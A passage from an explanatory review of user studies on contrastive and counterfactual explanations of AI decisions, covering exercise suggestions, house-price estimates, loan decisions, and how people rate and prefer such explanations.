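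An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of pilates, including that it is gentle and that Natalie can do it indoors in a group. The contrastive version is that many people would choose resistance training, and it may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility.

To find the differences, the program scores each exercise on how well it suits Natalie's fitness, goals and preferences, using weights learned from an expert's choices. It then subtracts the foil's weighted score on each point from the suggestion's. A positive difference favours the suggestion, a negative one favours the foil, and the program drops any point where the difference is zero. This is much like Merrick and Taly's treatment of Ana and Carla, where debt and income got opposite signs. A language model turns the remaining differences into sentences.

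Buçinca and colleagues trained a second model on the choices of ordinary people. The foil is the answer this model predicts a typical person would be most likely to give instead of the AI's. They compared this foil with a randomly chosen one and with the participant's own answer, given before the AI made its suggestion.

The analysis covered 628 people. They each made five decisions alone, then 14 with whatever help their group received, then five more alone. The table gives the share of correct answers in the last five, adjusted for how well people did in the first five.

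| Help in the middle stage | Correct afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| Suggestion with an ordinary explanation | 39% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a random foil | 41% |
| Suggestion contrasted with the participant's own answer | 43% |
| Suggestion contrasted with a predicted foil | 47% |

People given an explanation that used the predicted foil scored 0.35 standard deviations higher than people given the ordinary explanation (95% confidence interval 0.11 to 0.60). They got about 0.4 more questions right out of five. Their advantage over people who had no help was 0.65 standard deviations, but this figure may be too high because Buçinca and colleagues excluded people who scored below 20% only from the groups that had AI help.

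The evidence that the choice of foil matters is weaker. The predicted foil beat the random one by 0.26 standard deviations, which was not quite statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Buçinca and colleagues point out that even a random exercise usually suits the person in some way. A random medical treatment would make a much worse foil, so the difference might be larger in medicine.

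More surprisingly, using people's own answers as foils didn't produce significantly more learning than an ordinary explanation. One reason may be that participants who already agreed with the AI got an ordinary explanation, since there was nothing to contrast. People whose own answers were used as foils also felt less competent and less free to choose than those who saw the predicted foil, perhaps because the AI seemed to be correcting them. This is not a strong argument against asking Ana for her foil, because she would be asking about someone else's decision, not having her own criticised.

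Contrasting the AI's suggestion with the predicted foil didn't protect people from bad advice. When the AI was wrong, people followed it 58% of the time, the same rate as with the ordinary explanation. In those cases the foil was an even worse choice than the suggestion, so comparing the two couldn't point people to the right answer. How competent people felt didn't correlate with how much they had learned.

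The experiment by Buçinca and colleagues is the best evidence here that contrast improves people's own decisions, but participants learned about exercise rather than about the AI. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its mistakes. When it was wrong, its suggestion came from the model of ordinary people's choices, while the explanation still used the expert's weights, so the reasons given had played no part in producing the suggestion. In Miller's terms, these are justifications, and they can teach people about a subject without being faithful to any model.

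### Whether changed inputs help people understand a model

The most popular tools return changed inputs, and researchers have tested few of them with people. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026) asked 236 people to estimate Dutch house prices with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's prediction. The other groups also saw either SHAP scores for each feature, a single changed house, or a range of changed houses. For Ana, a range might be "with your debt of 20, any income from 50 to 60 would have been enough". A range is closer to the general rule that Buijsman requires of an explanation.

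In the first stage, people saw the prediction and explanation and estimated the true price. Only the group with ranges did significantly better than the group with no explanation. The single changed house also seemed to help, by about three quarters as much, and the differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant. Röber and colleagues' conclusion that ranges are clearly superior is therefore too strong.

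The second stage tested understanding better. People saw a house without the AI's prediction and had to guess both the true price and the price the AI would predict. No kind of explanation made them significantly better at either guess. People can evidently use an explanation to improve an estimate without learning how the model behaves.

In the last stage, people chose whether to rely on the AI or themselves. Those who had seen ranges relied on the AI more than those who had seen no explanation, but the difference disappeared when Röber and colleagues hid three of the ten features. The AI was usually more accurate than the participants, so relying on it was generally sensible. As with Winikoff's robot, the result can't show whether the explanations would help people notice a bad model.

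The experiment also provides little evidence about whether contrast helps, because the participants didn't choose the foil. Every changed house showed what would lower the AI's prediction by €50,000. A participant trying to estimate a price had no particular reason to ask about that difference, and might have learned more from a comparison with the house next door.

According to Röber and colleagues, people in earlier studies consistently report that counterfactual explanations are useful or satisfying, but only some studies find that people perform better on a task with them. In *The Role of Explanation Styles and Perceived Accuracy on Decision Making*, Chae, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 179 participants each judge four loan applications before and after seeing an explanation. The AI was wrong about two of the four, so an explanation that merely made people agree with it would improve two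 decisions and spoil two. This design can therefore separate better decisions from mere agreement. The AI's stated accuracy and the style of explanation both had significant effects, although four cases per person are few for measuring skill.

### Ratings and preferences

Asking people what they think of an explanation is much easier than testing what they learned from it. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* reports a study in which 167 people rated counterfactual explanations on whether they were understandable, plausible, detailed enough and satisfying, and on whether the model's prediction seemed accurate. The five ratings mostly rose and fell together, and a single underlying factor accounted for 74% of the variation. People may therefore have been reporting one general impression, and a high score for "understandable" would then be weak evidence about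 understanding in particular.

People's preferences also depended on the subject. For mushrooms, which the model classed as edible or poisonous, they tended to prefer explanations with fewer and smaller changes. For obesity, which had seven possible classes, they preferred explanations that covered more of the features important to the model. A tool that always makes the smallest change would therefore suit people for mushrooms but not for obesity.

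Some studies measure only which explanations people prefer. *From Facts to Foils* (2025) told people that all the explanations were correct, then asked them to choose between causal and counterfactual explanations of what a smart building had done. Their choices can show which style they would like their home to use, but not whether they would notice an incorrect explanation or understand the system any better.

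Preference is a better measure when the aim is recourse. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), people imagined that a lender had refused them credit and chose which of two changes they would be more willing to make. A model of their preferences predicted these choices with 84% accuracy, and matched them much better than simple closeness did. A lender could use such a model to give Ana advice she might be willing to follow, even if the advice didn't explain any better why she was refused.

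The feature that makes an explanation important can also make it unpopular. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) found, with about 200 people, that satisfaction depended most on whether the suggested change seemed feasible and whether people trusted the explanation. Fairness had no clear influence. If a lender refused someone because of her ethnicity, a truthful explanation would probably score badly on feasibility, since she cannot change her ethnicity, but she would need that explanation to challenge the decision.

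The most useful answer can also differ from the philosophically correct one in ordinary cases. "Ben earns 55 and you earn 40" answers Ana's question about Ben, but she might prefer to hear that an income of 50 would get her the loan. A researcher could test what she understood from either answer by asking her to predict the decision for someone who earns 60 and owes 35. If she had concluded that an income of 50 is always enough, she would predict approval, but the score is 25 and the application goes to review.
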